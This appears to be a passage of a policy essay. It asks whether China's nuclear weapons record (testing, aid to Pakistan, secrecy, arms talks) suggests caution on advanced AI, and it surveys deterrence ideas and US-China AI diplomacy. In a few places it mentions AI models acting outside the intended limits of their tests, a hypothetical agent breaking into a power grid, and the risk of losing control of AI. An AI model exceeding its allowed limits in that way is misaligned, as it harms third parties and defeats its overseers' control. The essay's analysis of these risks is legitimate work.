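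SWP's estimate of the explosion's size has a similar weakness, because it assumes that China set off a decoupled explosion. The State Department put the apparent yield at about 10 tons. Decoupling in hard rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so SWP calculates a true yield of 200 to 400 tons. It argues that this is too large for the non-nuclear experiments the treaty permits, which suggests a nuclear explosion. Without the assumption of decoupling, the signal could have come from an ordinary blast of around 10 tons or from an earthquake.

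Other methods have not settled the question. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) searched three days of monitoring data for signals resembling those of known earthquakes and explosions in the region. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on June 22. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, so he suspected mining and other industrial activity as the cause. The time of the alleged test, 9:18 UTC, falls within those hours, when blasting in the region seems to be common. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They caution that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

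China had reasons to test. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies, which found that explosions below 100 tons could help make warheads safer or develop simple low-yield weapons, and that somewhat larger ones could improve more advanced designs. The Pentagon thinks China is developing low-yield warheads. China has also built new tunnels and buildings at Lop Nur, although SWP notes similar work at the American and Russian sites. Rodgers and Bermudez add that a permitted safety experiment might have gone wrong and produced a small nuclear yield.

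The US government may have better evidence that it cannot publish. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) thinks the US made its assessment with high confidence, partly because no authorized member of Congress has disputed it. However, anyone without access to that evidence has to treat the accusation as unproven.

If the treaty were in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection. Inspectors could have searched for radioactive traces near the source of the signals. China could have used the same procedure to clear its name. The procedure is unavailable partly because neither government has ratified the treaty. China also declined an invitation from the Biden administration to observe the US test site in Nevada. The refusal shows that China was willing to give up little to make its moratorium more credible, but it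 is not evidence that China tested in 2020, since accepting might have created an expectation that China would open Lop Nur in return.

### Helping others build the bomb

In the 1960s, China's government thought more countries should have nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Chen Yi told reporters so in 1965, and the government denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower scheme to monopolize the bomb. The treaty was unequal in China's favor, since China could have kept its weapons while its neighbors promised not to acquire any.

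China's worst lapse involved Pakistan, which was also a rival of India. American officials concluded that in the early 1980s China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had already tested. Abdul Qadir Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, later wrote that China had also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. China denies helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons. But when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and 2004, it handed over plans for a Chinese bomb that it had bought from Khan's smuggling network. China had apparently shared the design with Pakistan and could not control its further spread.

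China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, but its behavior took longer to change. In 1995 a state-owned Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges at a laboratory that international inspectors could not visit. The United States considered sanctions. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international inspection, and the United States did not impose them. China issued its first comprehensive nuclear export regulations in 1997, added rules for dual-use goods in 1998, and in 2004 joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls.

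American pressure best explains the timing. China's 1996 promise came directly out of the dispute over the magnets. In 1997 China also agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in return the United States allowed its companies to sell China civilian reactors.

Self-interest helps explain why the change lasted. China wanted foreign technology, and after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 it wanted to repair its reputation. It also had growing reasons to fear proliferation near its borders, since a nuclear-armed North Korea might lead Japan or South Korea to want nuclear weapons too. The export controls remained in place after the particular rewards that had encouraged them were gone.

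New beliefs probably mattered too, but their effect is harder to isolate. The test ban negotiations helped create a community of Chinese arms control specialists, and officials who had once treated proliferation as a blow against the superpowers began to describe it as a danger. But after joining the suppliers' group, China still sold Pakistan more power reactors. The group's rules normally forbid such sales to a country that does not put all its nuclear facilities under inspection, but China said an agreement made before it joined covered these sales. The reactors are under inspection, so selling them was much less dangerous than handing over a bomb design, but China evidently still valued its friendship with Pakistan more than the spirit of the rules.

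This is probably the most encouraging part of the nuclear record for people who hope to influence China's conduct on AI. China gave up a dangerous practice that it had once defended on principle, largely because another government penalized it for the practice and offered something in return for stopping. But the change took more than a decade, and by then others already had the design.

### Talks about limits

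China has never agreed to a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited it to join arms control talks with Russia, and China refused. Fu Cong of the Foreign Ministry said China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level, which he knew would not happen. But the complaint behind his offer was reasonable, because a freeze would have fixed China's arsenal at a small fraction of the American and Russian ones, while an equal ceiling anywhere near their level would have allowed China to build thousands of warheads.

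The problem became more urgent when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. DiNanno complained the next day that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls", and said the next agreement had to include countries besides Russia. WTOP reported that month that Beijing had balked at any restrictions on its arsenal, although Chinese and American delegations met in Geneva.

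China has been more willing to talk about doctrine and risk, but the talks are fragile. Chinese and American officials held arms control consultations in Washington in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States tends to think such talks matter most when relations are bad, while China seems to treat them as a benefit it can withdraw when relations get worse. Talks about AI could break down for the same reason, even if both governments still feared the technology.

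Two months after the suspension, in September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific. It notified the United States, France and some other countries beforehand, which surprised Kristensen and colleagues, but it did not notify Japan or the Philippines. The warning was sensible, because an unexpected launch could have caused alarm. It also revealed only what American satellites would have detected a few minutes after the launch.

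Contacts resumed in 2026. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that officials from all five recognized nuclear powers met privately in New York in the week of October 5. American officials had also disclosed quiet talks with China about its buildup and the alleged test. Atwood and Winkie (2026) described an American push, amid concerns about a new arms race, for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. CNN reported that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that it had not. The denial is discouraging because visits would be a notable change for China, though governments often deny an offer while they are still negotiating over it.

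The United States has not made agreement easy. On October 8 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department gave a presentation in New York that several diplomatic observers called confrontational. The American invitation to the event had called the international norm against testing "an illusion". When its accuser describes the norm this way, China has little reason to open Lop Nur to strengthen it.

### The case for secrecy

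China keeps its warhead numbers secret and no longer reports its civilian plutonium. Chinese officials and strategists argue that a weak country needs this secrecy. During the Cold War, the United States could safely reveal the size of its arsenal because no enemy could hope to destroy thousands of weapons at once. China had a much smaller force and relied on attackers being unsure whether they had found every missile. A published total would have made it easier for them to be sure.

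That was a strong argument then, and it still applies to the locations of mobile missiles. It is a much weaker reason to hide the total number of warheads. Disclosing that China has 620 warheads would not help anyone find a missile truck hidden in a tunnel, and satellites have already found the silos. China could also announce a ceiling without revealing how close it was to reaching it, or resume its plutonium reports, which do not cover missile locations. China has become more secretive about plutonium even though its growing arsenal depends less on secrecy for protection.

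Secrecy, like ambiguity about the no-first-use pledge, can backfire by giving American planners a reason to buy more weapons. Chinese leaders presumably know this, but they may think American planners would assume the worst anyway, or they may want to keep their own options open. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses, such as the faulty silo lids, from an enemy and the Chinese public.

### The biological weapons comparison

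In 1984 China joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The US State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it cannot tell whether China completely dismantled it. The department has also raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes. China rejects the accusations and denies that it ever had such a program. Since much of the same research can serve either vaccines or weapons, outsiders have no good way to tell which government is right.

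China has supported adding a legally binding system of verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose secrets in biodefense and the drug industry. China's support carried little risk once American opposition made the system unlikely to be adopted, much like its offers of a mutual no-first-use treaty. Still, the dispute shows that China is not the only government to resist inspections that might reveal its secrets.

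### Inspection and an AI agreement

China's record is fairly good evidence of two kinds of restraint. It has apparently gone thirty years without a large nuclear test, and it stopped giving other countries the kind of help it once gave Pakistan. In both cases other powers accepted similar limits or offered China something in return. China has shown little sign that it will accept limits on the size of its nuclear forces, or let foreigners inspect them, while it considers itself the weaker side.

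This would be a serious obstacle to an AI agreement. Seismographs thousands of kilometers away can detect a large nuclear explosion, so China could join the test ban's monitoring network without admitting anyone to Lop Nur. Satellites can find a large data center and perhaps estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running an online shop. An agreement to limit training would probably need inspectors inside data centers, or devices on the chips to report their use. The buildings would contain commercial secrets and possibly military ones, and China would suspect the inspectors of spying. American companies would have similar fears about Chinese inspectors.

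The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, is a more hopeful precedent. China has since let international inspectors into its commercial chemical plants many times. The rules are the same for every member, the inspectors work for an international body, and plants can protect information unrelated to chemical weapons. China also allows the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect some of its civilian nuclear facilities. China evidently can accept inspectors when they do not threaten its most important military forces. This precedent applies to AI only as long as Chinese leaders see data centers as more like chemical plants than missile bases.

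The dispute over June 2020 also suggests that such an agreement needs a procedure for investigating suspected violations that works from the first day. The test ban's inspection procedure is still not in force after thirty years because some of the required countries have not ratified the treaty. In the meantime, the United States has tried to improve its remote monitoring. On September 30, 2026, it set off chemical explosives underground to learn what a low-yield nuclear test would look like, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). A government that suspected a secret AI training run might start its own rather than wait years for better evidence.

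## How AI differs from nuclear weapons as an object of restraint

Compliance with an AI agreement would be hard to verify, but a habitually cautious country might not need much inspection. The third premise of the argument for Chinese caution is that China has this habit, and that what restrained it with nuclear weapons would also restrain it with AI. This is plausible only if China's reasons for keeping few nuclear weapons are also reasons to be careful with AI.

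Klyman and Piliero list ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share and ten that only AI has. The equal count doesn't settle whether the analogy holds, because most of these features have little to do with why China was restrained. The comparison below covers only those that do.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Does China's restraint carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is enough | A few surviving warheads can deter | More capability keeps paying | Poorly |
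| When danger arises | Mainly in use | In training and internal use as well as after release | Poorly |
| Where danger comes from | Enemies, false alarms, disloyal officers | All of these, and the system itself | Partly |
| Who builds it | The state, at a cost | Companies, for profit | Poorly |
| Proof of harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable disaster | Poorly |
| Who could be ruined | Both sides in a war | Everyone, including the developer | Well |
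| Who can stop it | The Party leadership | The Party leadership, if it knows what companies are doing | Partly |
| Fear of falling behind | Sped up acquisition | Speeds up development | Well, but it works against caution |

### The differences

China's leaders could settle for a small arsenal because its purpose was narrow, and some finite number of weapons would be enough even for the purpose of today's larger force. No fixed level of AI capability would be enough in the same way, because a better model writes better software, speeds up drug research and finds more holes in an enemy's networks. Nuclear technology had far less to offer in peacetime. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, notes that the economic boost expected from nuclear energy proved marginal for both superpowers. Zhou Enlai could call extra bombs a waste of money, but his successors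 treat AI as a key engine of growth, as the Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2025.

This contrast may be exaggerated. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often matters more than whether it invented them. A government that believed this could stay some months behind the best models and lose little, which would be the closest equivalent in AI to having a sufficient nuclear arsenal.

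Nuclear weapons can also be stored safely. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a warhead in a depot is inert, so China could own hundreds and still show restraint by leaving them there. An AI model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has seen it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a Californian institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, says that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that later refinements can add abilities nobody foresaw. A company may therefore discover what a model can do only after building it. If its engineers are already using the model to write code or run experiments, that use counts as deployment when assessing the risk of losing control of it.

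Governments mostly have to control people when they handle nuclear weapons, but with AI they also have to control a system that might outwit them. This difference favors caution. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, apparently in part because the Party did not fully trust its officers. Leaders who worry about a disloyal general have good reason to worry about a machine they understand less well. This distrust is probably the motive for China's nuclear restraint that applies best to AI, although it only affects how China handles a weapon once it exists.

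China's AI companies have customers all over the world, whereas its bomb makers supplied only the state. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 of the notable machine-learning models of 2023 and governments built two. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models. Holding back on AI would reduce China's growth and influence abroad, while holding back on warheads saved it money.

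It is also harder to give up only the dangerous part of AI. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and international inspectors have long experience of checking this. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* contrasts this with AI, where the same model can both advance scientific research and help someone kill people.

Finally, the dangers of AI are more disputed than those of nuclear weapons. Nobody had to persuade Mao that atomic bombs could destroy cities. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that nuclear dangers are stark and objective, while AI is "a blank canvas" on which countries and companies each depict the risk that suits them. Americans emphasize frontier models, the field their companies lead, and Chinese officials object to a few nations monopolizing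 the subject. A Chinese official can therefore interpret a sincere American warning as an attempt to keep China down.

Knowing what the bomb could do did not stop China from deciding to build one less than ten years after Hiroshima. Hiroshima had made even a few bombs frightening, so Mao could expect a handful to deter a superpower. An AI disaster might scare governments into caution, or it might convince them that they need the technology.

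### The likenesses

Nuclear war and runaway AI could both ruin the country that started them. According to a publication from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Chinese and American experts increasingly recognize that some AI risks are too large for any one country to handle. The shared danger is in one respect greater with AI, because a nuclear attacker might escape retaliation by striking first, while a government has no comparable protection from its own runaway AI system.

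The Party controls both technologies centrally, but its control of AI is more limited. It decided how many warheads to build, and it controls them because trusted units physically hold them. It could order a Chinese company to stop training a model more easily than most governments could, but it relies on companies and local officials to report what they have, and it cannot recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

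There is one encouraging nuclear precedent for this problem. Klyman and Piliero recount that the United States shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorization. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has called for an AI equivalent, a safety technology that each country would want its rivals to use. China's leaders would have their own reasons to want one, since it would strengthen their control over Chinese companies and AI systems.

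The last similarity is the fear of falling behind. If the fear of "technical lagging" that Li Bin describes extends to AI, Chinese officials will want to be able to build whatever the Americans can build.

### A problem of acquisition

China showed restraint in how many nuclear weapons it built and in its policy on using them, but not in acquiring them. It did shelve the neutron bomb, but by then it already had the weapons it considered essential.

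The most important choice with advanced AI is whether to train and run a system that its developers may not be able to control, which is largely a choice about acquisition. China's nuclear record suggests that its government acquires a strategic technology as fast as it can and is then fairly careful with it. Such care would help with some dangers, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons or using it to attack another country. It would help much less with loss of control, because it might begin too late.

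Countries acquire advanced AI more gradually than they acquired the bomb. Companies train one model after another, each somewhat more capable, so a government has many chances to slow down. Its willingness to do so will depend partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### How a rival changes the acceptable risk

A small model shows how strong this effect can be. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a government has a powerful new AI system and must decide whether to deploy it now or wait. Deploying carries a chance p of a catastrophe that costs L. If the government waits, there is a chance r that a rival deploys first. The rival's system carries the same risk of catastrophe, and coming second imposes a further loss D. The expected losses are:

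Deploy now: pL

Wait: r(pL + D)

Deploying looks better when pL is the smaller of the two, which means when:

p < rD / ((1 − r)L)

The right-hand side is the highest risk of catastrophe that the government would accept. With L = 100, it varies as follows:

| Chance that the rival deploys first (r) | Loss from coming second (D) | Highest acceptable risk (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |
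| 0.5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.80 |

When the rival's chance of deploying first rises from 10 to 50 percent, the government accepts a 20 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 2 percent. Its values, including its fear of the catastrophe, haven't changed, but an observer who saw only its decisions might conclude that it had become reckless.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much stricter standard from the American bomb project. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set a limit of about three in a million on the chance that an atomic explosion would destroy the world. At r = 0.5, the model produces that limit only if the catastrophe is more than 300,000 times as bad as coming second. That ratio is reasonable for human extinction but not for a very bad industrial accident. A government's caution therefore depends a great deal on which of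 these its leaders have in mind.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a bleaker version of this reasoning. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it, so the rational move is to ignore the risk. Under the formula, deploying does come out as the better choice once r exceeds about 0.83, even if catastrophe is certain, but only because the loss from coming second is added to the catastrophe. A destroyed country has no position left to lose, so D should apply only when there is no catastrophe. With that change, the threshold at r = 0.5 falls to about 0.17 and never reaches 1, however likely the rival is to go first. Fear of a rival could then justify taking a large risk, but a government would still have to weigh that risk.

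How much China would lose by coming second in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) may depend on nuclear weapons. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, a United States that lost this race would lose its power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. China should likewise be able to defend its territory if enough of its missiles would survive an attack. Its nuclear buildup could then make caution with AI less risky, even if the buildup itself looks reckless. But if Chinese leaders expect American AI to find and disable their missiles, they have an enormous amount to lose by coming second and a strong reason to hurry.

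The model leaves out a good deal:

- **The benefits of deployment.** If deploying now brings a gain of 5, the acceptable risk at r = 0.1 rises from 2 to about 8 percent. Even with no rival at all it is 5 percent.
- **What waiting is for.** Developers could use the time to make the system safer, which makes waiting more attractive than the model implies.
- **The rival's reaction.** Each government's haste raises the other's estimate of r. A credible offer to wait might lower it. Deploying first also doesn't stop the rival from deploying later and adding a second risk.
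- **Companies.** A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it may accept risks that would be foolish for the country.
- **What happens afterward.** RAND researchers argue that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding AI failures. That would make D smaller, or at least temporary.

Leaders also don't know p, the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two governments with the same values could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred, and nothing in the nuclear record shows what China's government would estimate.

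### Accidents as the better precedent

Some critics think nuclear weapons are the wrong precedent for AI risk. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley begin *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) by observing that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at a power station, Chernobyl, while most attention was on the superpowers' arms race. They expect an AI catastrophe to come from a similar mixture of bad engineering and official bungling, most likely in China.

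Drexel and Kelley cite China's record of industrial and biological accidents as evidence. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports that contaminated blood was spreading HIV, and at least a million people became infected. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It did not acknowledge that COVID was spreading between people until January 20, 2020, after seven million people had traveled out of Wuhan. Public anger over the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision of 2011 led to promises of reform, which Drexel and Kelley say had limited effects.

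Drexel and Kelley attribute this pattern to what they call disaster amnesia. Officials hide bad news to protect their careers, and censors remove what does get out, so neither the public nor the government learns from accidents. In a 2022 survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. They add that ambitious challengers usually take more risks than established leaders. They argue that being behind does not make China safe, because its companies can copy foreign models and strip out the safety features. Kelley told Joe Webster, in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, that few people in China were warning about AI and that whistleblowers there had essentially no protection.

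Two later CNAS reports repeat the charge. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) describes an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will originate in China, and *Promethean Rivalry* says the country's deficient safety culture is probably the greatest risk. Drexel worked on both, so they are better read as one sustained argument than as independent confirmation.

The accident record has an advantage over the nuclear one because it shows how Chinese institutions behave when something goes wrong and the people responsible would prefer to keep it secret. The nuclear program supplies similar evidence, though, such as the unwarned soldiers at its test site and the faulty silo lids.

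To show that China is more dangerous than other countries, a list of disasters is not enough. It would take a comparison of accident rates in similar industries, including ones where China has done well. Chinese airlines, for example, crashed often in the 1990s and then became much safer. Optimism about AI in a survey is also weak evidence, since people who look forward to using AI may still want its makers to test it.

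The picture of China as unable to discuss AI danger is also out of date. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment reported that the Chinese AI community's views on safety had shifted significantly over the previous two years. In June 2026 the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper, published an article by Li Zheng (2026), *携手共防AI“切尔诺贝利时刻”* (roughly, "Joining Hands to Prevent an AI Chernobyl Moment"). It gave much the same warning as Drexel and Kelley had. Li, who works at a state-linked institute in Beijing, blamed a "worship of speed" in the industry and called for outside safety tests and mandatory registration of major models.

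Li's article does not answer their main point, however. It criticizes the American approach by name and mentions no Chinese company or accident. Publishing a warning about a future disaster is easier than reporting one that has just happened. Users around the world would notice if a popular Chinese model misbehaved, but an accident inside a laboratory would be much easier to hide.

The accident argument's implications for American policy are also unclear. *Promethean Rivalry* recommends extending the American lead as far as possible. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that people are using the supposed AI arms race with China to justify abandoning risk thresholds that survived the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, citing Drexel and Kelley among its examples. In the model above, a faster American program raises r for China, and a larger American lead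 may raise D. If Chinese developers are as careless as Drexel and Kelley fear, giving them another reason to hurry is dangerous, unless the United States can also keep them from building the riskiest systems.

### Could AI powers deter each other?

If threats could hold China back, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think, its disposition would matter less. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start with covert interference, go on to cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centers.

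MAIM resembles MAD less than its name implies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAD rests on retaliation while MAIM rests on preemption, and compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The closest nuclear precedent is therefore an attempt to keep another country from acquiring the bomb. Such attempts at least target the right stage for AI, but their record is mixed.

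Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would lead China to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A superintelligence would leave no fallout to detect. American and British weather aircraft caught fallout from the Soviet Union's secret first atomic test on paper filters, and even then, the Modern War Institute notes, some senior officials refused to believe the test had happened.

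Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI points out that engineers can restart damaged training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both AI programs but stopped neither. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it destroyed, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

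The threats may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja have good answers to some of these objections. They argue that preemption works even if nobody can tell who did it, and that governments often deter each other without precise lines. They do propose one line, the point at which large numbers of AI systems start doing AI research without people. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to intervene. A threat that can't stop a rival might also still push it toward safer methods. Finally, they argue that the danger of a hasty attack comes from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections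 would reduce that danger.

Their case is weakest on how long a rival would remain vulnerable. They think today's data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. But China once began digging a plutonium complex into a mountain for protection. An underground data center would be expensive and hard to cool, but a government that expected sabotage might think it worth the cost, or might spread the work over many smaller sites. The threat of sabotage would then make the program harder to monitor without making the government any more careful.

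Other proposals try to avoid this. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to build resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War. If each country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, neither would have to panic about coming second. In the model, this makes D smaller. Chinese strategists should find the idea familiar, since assured retaliation also depends on surviving a first strike.

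## What Chinese leaders have said and offered on AI danger

China and the United States have reached one understanding that covers both nuclear weapons and AI. On November 16, 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

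### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The statement commits each side only to leaving the decision to a person. It is not a treaty, it provides for no inspections, and the two leaders did not define control. Either military may still use AI to watch for missile launches, sort intelligence, choose targets or pass on orders. If Xi had two minutes to respond to a warning generated by software, China would keep its word as long as he gave the order himself. China's move toward launch on warning makes this scenario more plausible.

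The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision about nuclear use. That should include judging whether a warning is real. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar commitment. China accepted the narrower commitment six months later.

Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, newspapers predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but the two leaders agreed only that their officials would talk about AI. The pledge took another year. China can hardly have objected to the substance, since the Party does not trust its generals with warheads and is unlikely to trust a computer with them. It may have been wary of any nuclear commitment that the United States had asked for. A limit on training powerful models would require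 China to give up far more and would presumably take much longer to negotiate.

Little has come of the statement since. Congress wrote a similar principle into American defense policy before Biden left office two months later. On November 19, 2026, Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "peace declaration" in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, sums up the contents as UN reform, more refined fuel, less interference from international courts and a vow against nuclear war that dates from 1985. Croucher's summary does not include human control of nuclear weapons, though the meeting was an obvious chance to get Russia to make the same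 promise.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese diplomats complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. The governments announced no second round before Biden left office.

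Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would accomplish. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the talks planned for September would be the two countries' first on AI under Trump.

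In July Xi set out China's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended in person before. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) gives the official summary:

1. Countries should encourage open-source AI, share technology and put it to use.
2. They should be more aware of the risks, keep AI "secure and controllable" and always under human control, and stop overstretching the idea of national security.
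3. AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations.
4. The United Nations should have an important role, and governments should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards.

The first two are in tension. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so encouraging open source makes it harder to keep every model under control. The second also combines a warning about AI with a complaint about American policy. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, places the speech in the context of export controls and corporate blacklists, and notes that it came shortly after Trump had attacked China on national television.

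The World AI Cooperation Organization also launched in July, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it with Shanghai as its likely home. Chinese diplomats said it would promote joint innovation, help poorer countries catch up and coordinate rules. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the conference. An organization built around spreading AI could still adopt safety standards, and poorer countries have good reason to want a say in them. But it could not restrain the companies with the most capable models unless the United States joined or at least copied its standards.

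In the days before Xi's September summit in Washington, China and the United States discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When the leaders met on September 24, Xi said that the two countries could exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse", and that "AI must be kept under human control". *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes these remarks from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting.

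Hours earlier Trump had given a different impression. He wrote on social media that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence" exactly where it was, and added, "That is China's position also." Super intelligence is Trump's new name for AI in general, so he was not claiming that Xi wanted to let companies build machines beyond human ability. He seems to have meant that neither government wanted new restrictions. In the Foreign Ministry's account, Xi said nothing that directly supports this, but he did not ask for restrictions on either country's AI development, so Trump may have been partly right.

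Each government's account is reliable evidence of what that government wants the world to hear, but not of what the other side thinks. According to the Chinese account, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity, a few weeks after he had called fears about it a hoax. The White House said the Chinese had agreed to adopt Trump's name for the technology, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports, but China's State Council continued to call it AI.

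### The incident line

At the Washington summit, China and the United States agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts, which each cover the agreements in one sentence with almost the same content. Neither sentence specifies what counts as an incident, who would respond on the channel or whether either government has to use it.

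Such a line could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test that went wrong. Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent them from retaliating. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes several cases in the summer of 2026 in which models acted outside the intended limits of their tests. Most of the models were American, but one was Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

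The main worry is that China might not answer a call in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China also suspended arms control consultations in 2024 because of a dispute over Taiwan. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact, and rightly holds that officials who already know each other are likelier to believe an explanation in a crisis. But China has tended to cut contact at such moments.

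The APEC meeting in Shenzhen added little. On November 19, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi's message to the same gathering was mostly about using AI and the digital economy to drive growth, and he urged governments to upgrade their industries with AI. He raised safety with Trump in private. The Foreign Ministry's account says he called for coordination against AI security risks and for human control, but it describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

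### Limits, inspections and thresholds

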